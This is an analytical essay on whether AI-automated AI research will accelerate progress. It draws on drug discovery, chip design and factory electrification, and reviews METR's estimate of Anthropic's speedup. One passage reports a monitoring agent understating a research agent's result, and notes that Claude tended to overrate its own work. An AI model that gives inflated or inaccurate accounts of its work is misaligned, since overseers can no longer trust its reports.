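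Forethought replies that Reed's argument applies to trained models, not to the methods used to train them. The AlphaZero method mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers designed the transformer for text, but it also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it to do physics. If AI researchers found a training method as efficient as human learning, models could learn each job from a modest amount of experience. A thousand people recording their work for four months would supply about 300 years of experience.

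The whole reply depends on that efficiency. If AI needed a thousand times as much experience as a person, 300 years of recordings would be worth less than four months on the job. Two of the three examples don't help much, since AlphaZero played millions of games with exact rules and a clear winner, and the transformer needs huge datasets in every field. The human example is much better, because people learn new jobs from little data. Reed would answer that evolution had the real world to test against. Forethought proposes that AI companies develop learning methods on some digital tasks and test them on very different ones, such as accounting software and government computer systems, along with a few real-world tasks. That seems a reasonable way to find a method that transfers, and it weakens Reed's claim that researchers would have nothing to test on.

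Reed's argument is stronger for work whose results take a long time to appear. Four months of recordings can show how a manager makes decisions, but not which decisions turned out well three years later. Chan and colleagues likewise expect fields such as biology to depend on slower, noisier and more expensive feedback. Some companies may also refuse to share their records. Even so, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a rapid acceleration in AI research.

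AI research itself needs much less contact with the outside world. Reed makes an exception for coding, where a company like Anthropic is its own customer, and Forethought notes that AI companies can watch their own research as closely as they like. But Forethought concedes that a shortage of data could significantly delay automating that research. There is plenty of recorded code but little recorded research judgement, and if reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly, companies may have to build training environments for most parts of the work.

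A rough calculation suggests that skilled labor would be a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic's index of AI-led work divides the company's research into 378 categories. If each needed 100 tasks, an illustrative number, the total would be 37,800. Even at $20,000 each, they would cost $756 million, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in half a year. If each task took a week of skilled work, they would occupy 1,000 people for about nine months. Many of those people would have to be experienced researchers, because few others could judge whether an experiment was worth running.

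## Earlier cases in which one stage of research was automated

Drug companies automated part of their research decades before AI companies did, and the results are well documented. To develop a drug, a company looks for a molecule that acts on the disease, tests it in cells and animals, runs three phases of trials in people, and applies to a regulator for approval. The search for molecules became much faster in the 1980s and 1990s. Combinatorial chemistry, which joins chemical building blocks in many combinations, increased the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold. In high-throughput screening, robots test large libraries of molecules against a protein involved in a disease, and the cost of these tests fell tenfold from the mid-1990s to 2012. Scannell and Bosley (2016) quote both figures from a 2012 review in *When Quality Beats Quantity*.

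### Faster drug discovery, fewer drugs per dollar

US regulators kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, while research spending continued to rise. Scannell reports in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. "Eroom" is "Moore" spelled backwards, after Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

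Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that the fall has stopped and approvals per dollar have been roughly flat since 2010. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* shows a less favorable trend, with the cost of bringing a late-stage drug from discovery to launch rising from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025. But Deloitte follows large companies, and Scannell warns that companies tend to attract attention after a success and then fall back to the average. A sample of well-known companies can therefore show a decline even when the industry has none.

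Amdahl's law explains why faster discovery couldn't help much. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that work before human trials takes 31 of the 117 months needed to develop a drug and accounts for 27% of the cost per approved drug, including money spent on drugs that fail. If all of this work were instantaneous and free, companies would develop drugs about 1.4 times as fast and get about 1.4 times as many for the same money. The 27% is approximate because it depends on an older study's ratio of preclinical to clinical costs. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* cites a figure of 33%, which would raise the limit on drugs per dollar to 1.5 times the current number.

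Finding better drug candidates would help more than finding them faster. Only 36% of drugs get through phase 2, which usually provides the first good evidence of whether a drug works. Based on figures from Sertkaya and colleagues, doubling that share would also yield about 1.4 times as many drugs for the same money, because companies would pay for fewer failures. But automation doesn't seem to have improved the candidates. Scannell and Bosley report that drugs are more likely to fail in human trials now than in the 1970s.

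They attribute this to the quality of the tests companies use to choose candidates. A test has high predictive validity if it ranks candidates by how well they would perform in patients. In their simulations, a drop of 0.1 in the correlation between test scores and results in patients could cancel out a 10-fold or even 100-fold increase in the number of candidates tested.

Suppose a company tests 1,000 molecules and picks the one with the highest score, which will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between scores and results in patients is 0.5, that molecule will on average perform 1.6 standard deviations better in patients than the typical candidate. If the correlation falls to 0.4, the company has to test more than 20,000 molecules to find one as good.

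Scannell suggests that the tests got worse because the good ones had already led to effective drugs. Researchers used animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure to find drugs that worked well in people. When the patents expired, those drugs became cheap generics, which now make up over 90% of US prescriptions. Few companies want to compete with them, so research has moved to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, for which laboratory models predict poorly. Scannell and Bosley present this decline in predictive validity as a hypothesis. It is hard to confirm because companies never measure most of the correlations between test results and results in people. Regulators also became more cautious over the same period, which made trials more expensive.

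### DNA sequencing and protein structures

DNA sequencing improved even more than chemistry did, becoming over a billion times faster between the 1970s and 2012. It has contributed to new treatments mainly for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. For these diseases, researchers can identify patients with the same genetic fault and reproduce it in a laboratory model. Scannell attributes part of the recovery since 2010 to such work. Half of the novel drugs approved in 2025 had the FDA's designation for rare diseases. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by a biotech investor, reports that drugs whose mechanism has genetic support are two to three times as likely to succeed.

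Sequencing has helped much less with common diseases, in which faults in single genes matter less. It raised output where it gave companies a better way to choose what to test in people, because that choice had been their bottleneck, but its speed alone did little for medicine.

Protein structure prediction is a newer case. Duraisamy writes in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* that working out one protein's structure used to take a whole PhD, while AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, can do it in seconds. It can do so only because it learned from structures that took people perhaps 100,000 PhD-years to measure. Benjamin Jones cites AlphaFold as an enormous gain on a narrow task that does little by itself to improve drug design as a whole.

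Drug approvals can't yet confirm this, because at 117 months per drug, a project that began with AlphaFold's help in 2021 would typically win approval around 2031. One reason to expect a small effect is that a protein's structure can show where a molecule might bind, but not whether binding there would help a patient. Another is that drug research became less productive over the 50 years to 2012, even though the working hours needed to determine a structure with X-rays fell to less than a thousandth of what they had been.

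### Chip design and weather forecasting

In chip design, automation made a much bigger difference. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand. Nvidia's H100, the chip used in many of the AI experiments described earlier, has 80 billion. An engineer who placed one transistor a minute would need more than 600,000 working years to lay out an H100. Engineers now write a description of what the chip should do, and software turns most of it into a layout.

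*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that research effort in the semiconductor industry grew 18-fold from the early 1970s to 2014. Moore's law implies that the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly three-million-fold over the same period. If chip design had not been automated, it would have stopped that growth within a few years.

Software can both produce a chip design and check it. It simulates the circuit and confirms that the layout follows the factory's rules, so engineers find most mistakes before the chip is made. Drug companies have no simulation of a patient that is nearly as good. Chip manufacturing also improved. Software that could arrange billions of transistors would have been of little use if factories were still making them as large as they were in 1971.

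Growth in chip density stayed at about 35% a year as chip design software improved, because manufacturers still had to find ways to make smaller transistors and build factories to produce them. The large benefit of automation was that it kept design from becoming the bottleneck.

The gain in speed was more obvious in weather forecasting. Around 1920 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand. In 1950 an early computer, ENIAC, took about a day to calculate each 24-hour forecast. Today's computers finish a forecast for the coming week long before the week is over. The method was useless until forecasts could be calculated before the weather arrived, so automating the calculation made the whole process possible. Forecasters also find out within days whether a forecast was right, with no extra work. AI models now do well at short-term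 forecasts too, but Duraisamy notes that they depend on more than 50 years of work on simulators and on ways of combining data from physical sensors.

### Slow stages and harder ideas

Output can disappoint after one stage of research is automated because another stage is still slow and hasn't been automated. Each improvement may also take more research than the last, since researchers have already found the easy ones.

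Bloom and colleagues measure this second effect through research productivity, which is the growth rate of some output divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculate that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Because chip density kept growing at the same rate while effort rose 18-fold, research productivity fell 18-fold. Each doubling of chip density took about 14% more effort than the one before. With a narrower count of research spending, productivity fell 8-fold and each doubling took 10% more effort, while with a broader count the figures are 26-fold and 16%.

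An article from Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to calling this "harder". A modern doubling adds millions of times as many transistors as one in the early 1970s, so it isn't surprising that it takes more people. The objection to the word is fair, but it matters little for AI research, because algorithmic efficiency also improves by doublings and the feedback loop depends on whether each doubling arrives sooner than the last.

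A slow stage can't by itself explain a fall in research productivity. If one stage becomes instantaneous and nothing else changes, productivity rises to a ceiling and stays there. Research productivity in chips fell even though much of the design work was automated and there were no clinical trials, so ideas can become harder to find without a bottleneck like clinical trials.

The drug figures are more ambiguous. Bloom and colleagues find that research effort on new drugs rose ninefold between 1970 and 2014. Productivity, the number of new drugs per unit of effort, fell 11-fold by 2007 but then partly recovered, and by 2014 it was down fivefold from 1970. This measure counts spending on trials as research effort, so productivity would fall if trials became more expensive, even if ideas were as easy to find as before.

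Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that the number of drugs in development rose almost fourfold, from 5,995 in 2001 to 22,940 at the start of 2026, while annual approvals roughly doubled. This helps to separate the two explanations, because a shortage of ideas should have made it hard for companies to fill their pipelines. The Century of Biology quotes one large company's reply to a start-up offering a drug candidate: "We already have more good drugs discovered than we can afford to prosecute."

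This fits Scannell's view that companies have plenty of ideas but lack good ways to test them. It doesn't prove it, because a longer list of candidates may just contain more bad ones. If good ideas are rare and the tests can't identify them, it is hard to tell whether companies are held back by a lack of good ideas or a lack of good tests.

Other medical research also shows a decline when output is measured in years of life saved rather than number of drugs. Bloom and colleagues calculate that each published cancer trial corresponded to more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over 1 by 2006. Part of the decline could reflect a growing number of small or repetitive trials.

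If each doubling in AI research took 14% more effort than the last, as it did with chips, a company would need about 43% more effort each year to keep doubling algorithmic efficiency every 4.5 months. Frontier companies' staff numbers have recently grown faster than that. If hiring stopped and labour were the only input, a doubling of researcher uplift would cover about two years of the increase. At this rate, the growing difficulty of finding ideas would use up much of the gain from partial automation, but acceleration would still be possible. Chips may be a poor guide to the rate, since chipmakers faced physical limits that don't apply to software.

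### How far AI research resembles these cases

AI research has no clinical trials, and automation already reaches a larger share of it than it reached of drug development. In drug development, the stages that became faster all come before human trials, and the work before human trials accounts for about a quarter of the cost. At Anthropic, AI at least collaborates with people in over 90% of research and development work. These figures measure different things, but the gap between them is large enough to make a limit as low as 1.4 unlikely for AI research.

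Feedback also comes much sooner in AI research. A drug takes about seven years to get from its first human trial to approval, so a company that adopts a better way of choosing molecules may wait that long to learn whether it worked. An AI company can find out in months whether methods that did well in small models also improve a large one. If a full-sized test takes three months, the company could complete more than 20 in those seven years, and correct its small tests each time their results didn't hold in the large model.

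AI companies also have a stronger reason than drug companies to make those corrections. Scannell argues that drug companies underinvest in better disease models because rivals share the benefit. Once a trial shows that a mechanism works in people, competitors can develop drugs that use it without paying for the model. AI companies can keep their methods secret, so a company that gets better at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones can benefit in every later experiment.

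Successful improvements are also easier to combine in AI research than in drug development. A new blood-pressure drug has to compete with the old ones, whereas an AI laboratory can usually add a new training method to those it already uses, even if their gains partly overlap.

The search for new model designs still has the features that caused trouble in drug discovery. Agents can produce candidates very cheaply, small training runs test them imperfectly, and the decisive test is too expensive to repeat often. Scannell and Bosley distinguish a test's predictive validity from its reliability, which is how consistent its results are when repeated. Random variation between training runs reduces reliability, and a laboratory can compensate by running more seeds. If a method works in small models but fails in a large one, as one from Anthropic's agents did on Claude Sonnet 4, the small test lacks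 predictive validity, and repeating it won't help. Running many more agents would produce more methods that fail in large models, unless the company also improved the test. Scannell told Lubroth that AI trained on results from disease models that predict poorly will only produce wrong answers faster.

The tests could also become less useful, as tests in medicine seem to have done. Once a company has adopted most of the improvements that small runs can detect, it will be left with ideas for which small runs are a poor guide, such as architectures whose advantage appears only with a lot of compute. No direct evidence yet shows that this is happening in AI research.

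Kernel work is closer to chip design because a computer can check each result easily and accurately. The history of chip design suggests that a great deal of kernel work could be automated too. A faster kernel is also useful as soon as it passes its tests, while a better chip layout has to be manufactured first.

Drug companies' experience is also a reason to choose measures of progress carefully. The number of molecules they made and tested rose for decades while drug approvals per dollar fell, and Scannell and Bosley note that managers who tracked the quantity of research sometimes made matters worse. The record number of experiments per researcher that OpenAI reported in August 2026 is also a measure of quantity.

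## Reorganising research around its slow steps

Drug companies had to keep testing in people however fast their chemistry became, because regulators required it, but an AI laboratory can change its process whenever one step becomes faster. This is the main objection to any calculation based on a fixed list of tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is a recent example of such a calculation. In its model, AI takes over a growing share of a fixed set of research tasks, and the tasks that only people can do limit research output. The model doesn't include the possibility that researchers drop a task or find another way to get its result.

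The computer scientist John Gustafson raised a similar objection to Amdahl's law in the 1980s. *Scalable Problems and Memory Bounded Speedup* (Sun and Ni, 1992) distinguishes fixed-size speedup, which is how much faster the same job finishes, from fixed-time speedup, which is how much more work people get done in the same time. Suppose AI makes 80 hours of the earlier 100-hour project ten times as productive. The project then takes 28 hours, a fixed-size speedup of 3.6. If researchers instead keep working 100 hours and divide their time as before, they get 820 hours' worth of work done, a fixed-time speedup of 8.2. The second figure is optimistic because it counts all the extra code and trials at full value.

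### How long electric factories took

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David made factory electrification a standard example of delayed gains from a new technology. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that ran the length of each ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines below. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, which turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electric motor in a factory to about 1883. Early motors replaced the steam engine but left the shafts and belts in place. At one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

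Factories later gave each group of machines its own motor, and eventually each machine had one. Without overhead shafts, factories could move into lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and change one department without stopping the others. By 1929, electric motors supplied about 78% of the power for driving machinery. According to figures that Devine reproduces, output per working hour in US manufacturing rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next ten years.

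The large gains from electricity came about 40 years after the first motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after 1914. They credit electricity with only part of the gains of the 1920s, because mass immigration from Europe had ended, wages had risen by at least half relative to prices, and employers had become more selective in hiring.

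AI research should adapt much faster, since a laboratory can rewrite its software without constructing a building. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies Charles Jones's idea that extra labour achieves little until people invent methods that use it well. Fast-thinking AI researchers might invent such methods in days or weeks. That is plausible for changes to how agents share code or queue experiments, but less so for changes that a company can judge only after a three-month training run.

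### Getting more from each experiment

One change is to think more before each experiment, which replaces experiment compute with inference compute. Suppose an experiment costs $500 and 1 in 20 works, so each improvement costs $10,000. If $50 of extra analysis per experiment raises the success rate to 1 in 15, the cost falls to $8,250. For experiments that cost $20, the same analysis would raise the cost of an improvement from $400 to $1,050. Extra analysis is therefore worthwhile mainly when experiments are expensive. The systems described earlier that predict research results suggest that larger improvements in the success rate are possible.

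Smaller experiments save compute, but Gundlach's tests suggested they can miss the most valuable ideas. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing past advances. Using cheaper hardware carries less of this risk. In an experiment by SkyPilot, which makes software for running jobs on rented chips, an agent with access to two types of chip worked out on its own that it could screen ideas on the cheaper type and retest the most promising ones on the better type.

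Stopping bad runs early saves the rest of their compute. If a team stops 95% of its runs a quarter of the way through, the same chips can test about 3.5 times as many ideas. Stopping at that point can't increase the number more than fourfold, because every idea still needs the first quarter of a run. But some good ideas will also look bad that early. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes agents that tried to train a small language model in fewer steps. One agent often stopped runs before the learning rate came down, as it does towards the end of training, so it never saw their final results. The agents also rejected some new methods without first retuning the basic settings, and the company suspects that some of them deserved a longer trial.

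Checking for bugs before a large run can save compute that would otherwise be wasted. If bugs spoil one large run in five, catching them all would give a company 1.25 times as many useful runs. Catching a third of them, the rate at which Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught the bugs behind past website incidents, would give it about 1.08 times as many. However, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

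### Many cheap attempts, reviewed by AI

A laboratory with cheap agents can also choose its experiments less carefully and run more of them. In two weeks, Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 training runs, using 14,000 chip-hours, and cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. That is a 2% gain on a problem where people had already found the easy improvements. The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods, but they depended on new ideas that people were publishing at the time. When the company required every idea to be new, the agents made no progress. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing.

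Running many experiments at once saves time but can use more compute. With 16 chips, SkyPilot's agent needed about 8 hours to reach a result that would have taken about 72 hours on one chip, according to a simulation. It finished 9 times as fast and used 1.8 times as many chip-hours. If the speedup fell short of 16 times only because some steps had to follow one another, those steps made up about 5% of the single-chip time, and no number of chips could have made the search more than about 19 times as fast.

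AI review can replace some of the human time needed to read the results of so many attempts. It uses little inference compute, but the reviewer's mistakes can go unnoticed. Prime Intellect used a monitoring agent to summarise progress, and it put one research agent's best result at 3,027 steps when that agent had already reached 2,949. The monitor had left out a run that the agent hadn't yet saved to the shared record, although it counted such runs for the other research agent, which ran on Claude, as the monitor did. People found the mistake only because they looked at the data themselves. Prime Intellect also noticed that Claude tended to overrate its own work, so using another developer's model as the reviewer might help.

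### Improving a model instead of replacing it

The longest step in AI research is usually the final training run. A company can avoid it for a while by improving a model it already has, through further training on new tasks, better tools, or software that runs the model more cheaply. These improvements take effect almost at once, but they can't change the model's basic design, because that usually requires training a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much progress these improvements can bring.

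A company can also make its training runs shorter. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of capability, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided the shorter run still keeps all the chips busy. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much this would slow acceleration once AI has fully automated research. Its central guess is that training efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. One further doubling would halve the length of training runs, so the whole cycle would become twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration would take about 20% longer.

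That result assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as research speeds up. If full automation arrived while runs still took months, the delay would be much greater. Forethought modelled this case with efficiency initially doubling about once a month, and calculated how many months the acceleration would take to run its course:

| Doublings before progress is twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
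|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

In this model, retraining doesn't stop the acceleration but makes it take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the estimates in months depend heavily on the assumed starting speed. Comparing the columns is more useful, because it shows how much a company would gain by shortening its training runs in advance.

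### Why more researchers may not finish sooner

All of these changes help a laboratory use more AI labour, but there may be a limit to how much it can use at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that research is limited by either the supply of raw inputs, such as researchers and chips, or "parallelization technology", whichever is scarcer. This term covers whatever allows people or machines to divide work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so it would count as parallelization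 technology.

Developing a filter for near-identical web pages shows how serial steps limit AI research. Suppose a team needs five trials to get the filter right, each trial takes two days, and each result determines what to try next. The work then takes ten days. A hundred more agents could start other projects, but they couldn't finish this one sooner because they would have to wait for the same results.

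The team could finish sooner by guessing ahead. If every trial leaves three possible next trials, the team could run all the possibilities at once, which takes 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 trials and two days. The work would go five times as fast but use about 24 times the compute. Finishing a chain of ten trials in two days would take 29,524 trials. Guessing ahead also works only if the team can list the options before seeing any results, and the most useful next experiment is often one that nobody would have thought of earlier.

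Most models of the feedback loop don't include such a limit. The models of Tadepalli and of Whitfill and Wu, for example, allow for duplicated effort only through an exponent, λ. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in research output makes progress ten times as fast, and a millionfold increase makes it a thousand times as fast. Duplication reduces the gain, but with enough researchers progress could still reach any speed. Trammell thinks this is implausible, and describes three possibilities for a world in which AI does all the research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, progress accelerates as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly than the labour supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, though more gradually. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate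 without making it rise indefinitely. Nobody has measured which possibility applies to AI research.

### What teams of agents have achieved

Trammell treats teams of AI agents as a technology for doing work in parallel. Agents should be easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and read each other's records without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-time gain from this. But copies of one model also share its biases. In Trammell's example, a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr together.

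OpenAI used very large teams of agents for its proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents, reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once. Human researchers still did part of the coordinating by deciding which version of the problem each group worked on and carrying insights between groups. Nobody tried the problem with a single agent, so it is hard to tell how much the number of agents helped. The same paper cites Anthropic's tests of teams of 1 to 100 agents on 24-hour tasks, in which scores rose with team size but with diminishing returns. In the paper's own agent organisations, code output grew more slowly than the number of agents while public communication grew faster, a problem that human organisations also have as they grow.

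*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports smaller experiments in which four agents working in parallel beat one agent on three of four tasks, by 21% on one of them. They brought no gain on the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model, which was the closest to AI research. Progress also slowed as the agents' sessions grew longer, even when the agents could communicate. Discarding the old sessions and starting new ones helped more, perhaps because agents with a long history keep returning to the same ideas.

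Some of the loss is duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that were improving the same program and shared notes. One posted a note claiming a feature, but the other had last checked the notes before then and built the same feature. The pair built two features twice within 13 minutes, and the second versions did not improve the best score.

Assigning roles seems to help more than sharing notes. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had agents speed up kernels, among other tasks. When agents shared their experience and had specialised roles, their kernels took 1.9–27.5% less time to run than those of agents working independently, and 1.3–33.9% less than those of agents that only shared experience. Sharing alone must have produced slower kernels than working independently in at least one case, since the 33.9% reduction exceeds the largest reduction relative to independent agents.

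*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for the returns to adding agents. A team's score out of 100 is 100 × g/(g + 1), where g is proportional to log(βN + 1) for N agents working for a fixed time. If β is 1 and ten agents score 50, a hundred would score 66 and a thousand 74. The formula can't settle Trammell's question, because its designers required it to approach a perfect score as the number of agents grows without limit. Trammell proposes a better test, which would give ever larger groups of agents the same research problem for the same length of time and measure how much the number that can work usefully rises with better coordination tools.

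### Which slow steps can go

Critics of Amdahl arguments point out that a laboratory needs only one good route to better AI. Forethought contrasts the "weakest link" view, in which any stalled input stops progress, with a "strongest link" view, in which a company switches to whichever method best uses abundant AI labour. If large experiments become the bottleneck, the company can work on small ones, on tools, or on training data. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the slowest of today's tasks as a permanent limit, as an observer in 1900 might have treated the shafts in factories.

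Forethought also sets out the sceptical reply that redesign helps only until the process is as good as it can be. After that, new ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows again unless something else grows. Redesign also doesn't help with some steps. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2026) argues that certain problems, including many physical simulations and sequences of decisions, require calculations that depend on one another and can't efficiently run in parallel. Training runs also require such calculations, at least with current methods.

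Laboratories can probably remove most of the delays caused by a shortage of human time, such as waiting for someone to write code, notice a failed run or pass on a result. They can shorten large experiments but probably not do without them. They have least control over chains of discoveries in which each result determines the next question, and over tests that depend on people or events outside the company.

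A serial step can still shrink a great deal. Suppose a company spends 100 days on research for each new model, followed by a 100-day training run. Making the research ten times as fast cuts the cycle from 200 days to 110, a 1.8-fold speedup. If the company also cuts the run to 30 days, the cycle takes 40 days, a fivefold speedup. On the same chips, the shorter run uses 30% of the compute, so the company gives up the equivalent of a 3.3-fold efficiency gain. The efficiency of training methods has recently doubled every 4.5 months, and at that pace making up the loss would take nearly eight months. If methods improved ten times as fast, it would take about 24 days.

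## How much AI has sped up AI development as a whole

The pace at which a laboratory's models improve should reflect both what it gains from faster coding and what it loses to slow experiments. METR made the most detailed attempt to measure this pace at one company. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

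METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR calls this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

### What the capability index shows

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), so the earlier trend must have been about 15.

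METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the same scores in other reasonable ways. The figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the acceleration. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.4 probably understates it.

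The estimate depends heavily on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old rate. The released models alone could also fit a single large jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old pace. The internal models are evidence against that return, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the chart well. Mythos models are reportedly larger than the Opus models before them, so some of the jump may be a one-time gain from size. In that case, the lasting acceleration is closer to 60% than to 90%.

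Benchmarks are also limited as a measure of progress. Models now score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's, which leaves little room to show improvement, and METR is unsure how well the scores reflect broader ability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons, the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI completes with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from the capability index are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measures on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening. This matters for estimates of acceleration, because a constant gap wouldn't affect them, while a widening one suggests that progress on real research tasks has accelerated less than the index has.

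OpenAI now tracks its own index, "OpenAI ECI", which its November account lists as a measure of research output alongside lines of code and numbers of experiments. An index is a better guide to overall progress than the other two measures, which OpenAI warned in September would probably grow faster than progress itself because research has many potential bottlenecks.

### The acceleration of 2024

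An index can't show what caused an acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, about as large an increase as METR measured at Anthropic. METR's task-horizon measurements show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that the change in its index roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with a greater focus on reinforcement learning. AI could hardly have caused the change, since even in early 2025 it wrote only a few percent of the code that Anthropic merged. Evidently, a new training method can roughly double the pace of progress without help from AI.

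METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after the April 2024 acceleration. The 1.9 therefore compares Anthropic's recent progress with a period when progress was already fast. If the two indices are comparable, Anthropic is now improving its models about 3.6 times (1.9 × 1.9) as fast as the whole field did before April 2024. The arrival of reasoning models can't explain the second acceleration, but another new method could.

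### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them.

If AI accounts for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reach the same figure in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They are part of the group behind *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

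Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted information, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

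METR also disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how the company divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, which METR disclosed too, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. These disclosures are a reason to trust METR's good faith, but the 80% is still a judgement about evidence that few people have seen.

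METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR's main estimate is right, partial automation has been enough to speed up progress substantially.

The acceleration may have been under way for some time. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

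### From a doubled pace to researcher uplift

Cotra's backward calculation, which put the researcher uplift at about ten, starts by converting overall progress into algorithmic progress. Suppose algorithms supplied two thirds of the old growth and training compute, which has kept its old pace, supplied one third. If a is the factor by which algorithmic progress speeds up, then

(2/3) × a + 1/3 = 2

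and a is 2.5. If algorithms supplied only half of the old growth, a is 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because both the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain.

The next step is from algorithmic progress to labour. With experiment compute on its old trend, a = L^b, where L is the researcher uplift and b is the weight on labour. Cotra's equal weights make b 0.5, hence the range of 4 to 9. Greenblatt's rule sets b at 0.55, which gives these results alongside other values:

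| Weight on labour (b) | Uplift needed if a = 2 | If a = 2.5 | If a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
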